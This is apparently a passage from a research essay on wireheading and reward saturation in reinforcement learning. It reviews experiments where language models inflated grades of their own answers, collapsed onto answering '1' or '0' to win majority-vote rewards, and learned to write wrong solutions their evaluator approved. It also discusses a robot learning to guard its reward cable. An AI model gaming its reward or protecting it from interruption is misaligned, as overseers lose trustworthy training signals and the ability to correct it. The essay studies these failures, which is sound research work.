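What the robot learns on average depends on whether its actions affect the interruptions. If a technician cuts the power at random times, a cut is equally likely after any action, so the resulting updates move the policy but average to zero. But suppose that leaving the power cable unguarded carries a 1% risk per step of a permanent end. Guarding it is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as the advantage of sweeping over waiting when the sensor worked. The learner therefore gets a gradient towards protecting the reward that is as strong as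 the original one. This requires no foresight from the robot, and whether a planning agent would defend its reward is a separate question.

GRPO responds differently because its advantages don't depend on earlier rewards. If the reward fails for all eight answers in a group, the model learns nothing from them. If it fails for only one, that answer gets a large negative advantage, which is the same however long the reward was constant before.

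### Language models that influence their own scores

In a few experiments, a language model's training reward approached its maximum because the model could influence its own score. David Africa and Ethan Ting describe one of the most direct of these experiments in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds using REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline. In each round, the model judged the sentiment of a film review, solved a single-digit sum or summarized a news article in one sentence, and then graded its own answer. In one condition, this grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward was the measured quality of the answer.

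When Llama graded its own summaries and those grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the summaries' measured quality stayed near 0.05. A model rewarded for measured quality reached a quality of about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its own grades in arithmetic, but it still got 75% of the sums right.

Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for sentiment. Africa and Ting suggest that models wirehead more on ambiguous tasks. But inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the average accuracy, so the lower figure for sentiment may only mean that the models judged reviews more accurately.

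The answer could get worse here because the reward depended only on the grade. Once the model gives high grades whatever it has written, every answer has the same expected return, so the expected gradient for the answer is zero. Individual sampled updates can still change the answer, because the program multiplies the score functions of the answer and the grade by the same advantage. An occasional low grade therefore also makes the answer before it less likely, whether that answer was good or bad.

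An average reward of 0.95 allows such variation. If 19 of every 20 grades were 1 and the other was 0, their standard deviation would be 0.22. Africa and Ting tracked reward and accuracy until the end of training, but did not report the size of the updates or how far the policy moved after the reward levelled off. Their experiment therefore shows that a model will inflate its grades, but not whether it then stops learning.

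In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded solutions by vote instead of grading them. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution with the most common final answer earned a reward of 1. They trained it with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each solution is the average reward of the other 31.

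Training on about 17,400 competition problems at first raised accuracy on separate tests about as fast as training with the true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same point, the reward and the model's distance from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model gave the answer 1 to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text.

If all 32 solutions have the same final answer, each reward equals its baseline and the vote contributes nothing to the update. A wireheaded agent would be in a very similar situation. The model kept producing nonsense and answering 1. However, Shafayat and colleagues also subtracted from the reward a small penalty for diverging from the original model, so the advantages may not have been exactly zero. They show examples of the collapsed behaviour but did not measure whether the policy kept changing.

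*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a similar collapse in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions with GRPO and a majority vote. At step 846, the model gave a final answer of 0 to two unrelated questions and received the full reward for both, although its reasoning was still coherent. For a question about a sugar solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. The other collapsed model wrote gibberish and also earned the maximum reward for agreeing with itself. The vote counts only the final answer, so it doesn't reward or penalize the text before it.

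The collapse is less likely on small sets of problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of a single competition, the reward approached its maximum and accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that the model no longer received useful gradients. They offer a similar explanation for a run on the easiest third of the large set, where the reward levelled off at about 0.9 and accuracy did not collapse in three passes.

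However, an average reward of 0.9 is weak evidence for vanishing gradients. If every solution independently matched the vote with probability 0.9, about 97% of groups of 32 solutions would still contain a disagreement. The signal would be small only if the disagreements were concentrated in a few problems. Shafayat and colleagues did not report gradient sizes for either run.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, came closer to measuring what happens. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes, using majority vote as the reward. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model's answers became more consistent with each other and less accurate.

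With 32 problems, the reward quickly approached 1. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, about half as much as with 512 problems. This fits the idea that updates fade when the reward saturates. But the figure covers the whole run, including the steps before saturation, so it can't distinguish a policy that stopped changing early from one that kept changing slowly. A better test would measure the divergence between successive versions of the model after the reward reaches 1.

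The reward can also saturate on wrong answers. He and colleagues picked 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was usually wrong. After 100 steps, the most common answer was wrong on every problem, while the reward was still converging towards its maximum. Accuracy on separate tests improved anyway, so a model can settle on wrong answers to its training problems without getting worse at mathematics in general.

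They also derive where such a policy should settle. For a fixed problem, let M be the original model's total probability of giving its most common answer. In the limit, each solution y that ends in this answer has probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) / M

where π_ref is the original model, and every other solution has probability zero. The model would thus keep all its different ways of reaching its favourite answer, in their original proportions. This describes a frozen policy that is far from idle.

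The result assumes that the most common answer to each problem never changes during training. In the collapsed models it evidently changed for many problems, to 1 in one model and 0 in the other. The derivation also solves for the best policy in each round, while real training takes only one step towards it. On the full training set, even the most stable settings He and colleagues found led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

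In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the model earned reward by answering questions about its own solutions. The researchers deliberately kept training it long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve of. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Because the reward was still rising, the run shows a stage before constant reward, when the model is still learning to exploit its evaluator.

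### Whether a frozen policy still pursues reward

A policy can keep a lever pressed without pursuing reward more generally. Turner and Christiano disagree about whether training produces reward-seeking policies, so their views lead to different predictions about a frozen policy.

If Turner is right, the robot may hold the lever only because seeing it sets off a trained routine. If someone moved the lever to another room, the routine would no longer start, and the frozen robot would not look for the lever. A policy of the kind Christiano expects could search for the lever or find another way to reach the sensor without new updates, because fixed parameters can still carry out a search.

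What the updates strengthened depends on how the robot came to jam the sensor. If it did so by accident, as in the example above, they mostly strengthened a particular movement in a particular place. If it jammed the sensor because it had worked out that this would bring reward, they strengthened that kind of reasoning. Turner accepts that this can produce an agent that seeks reward, but doubts that it is the usual outcome.

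Christiano's argument depends on reward-seeking policies earning more than others. Once the reward is the same whatever the agent does, they earn no more than other policies, so training stops favouring them. If a policy already tends to seek reward, training doesn't remove that tendency either. An interruption to the reward can make training favour reward-seeking again, because a policy that finds a way to restore the reward will earn more than one that repeats an old routine.

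Researchers could test whether a policy is pursuing the reward or only repeating a habit by freezing it and changing what earns the reward. The self-training experiments did not include this test. For the model that answers 1 to everything, researchers could stop counting 1 as a valid vote and tell the model about the new rule. It would go on answering 1 if it had only a habit, but might settle on 2 if it was pursuing the reward.
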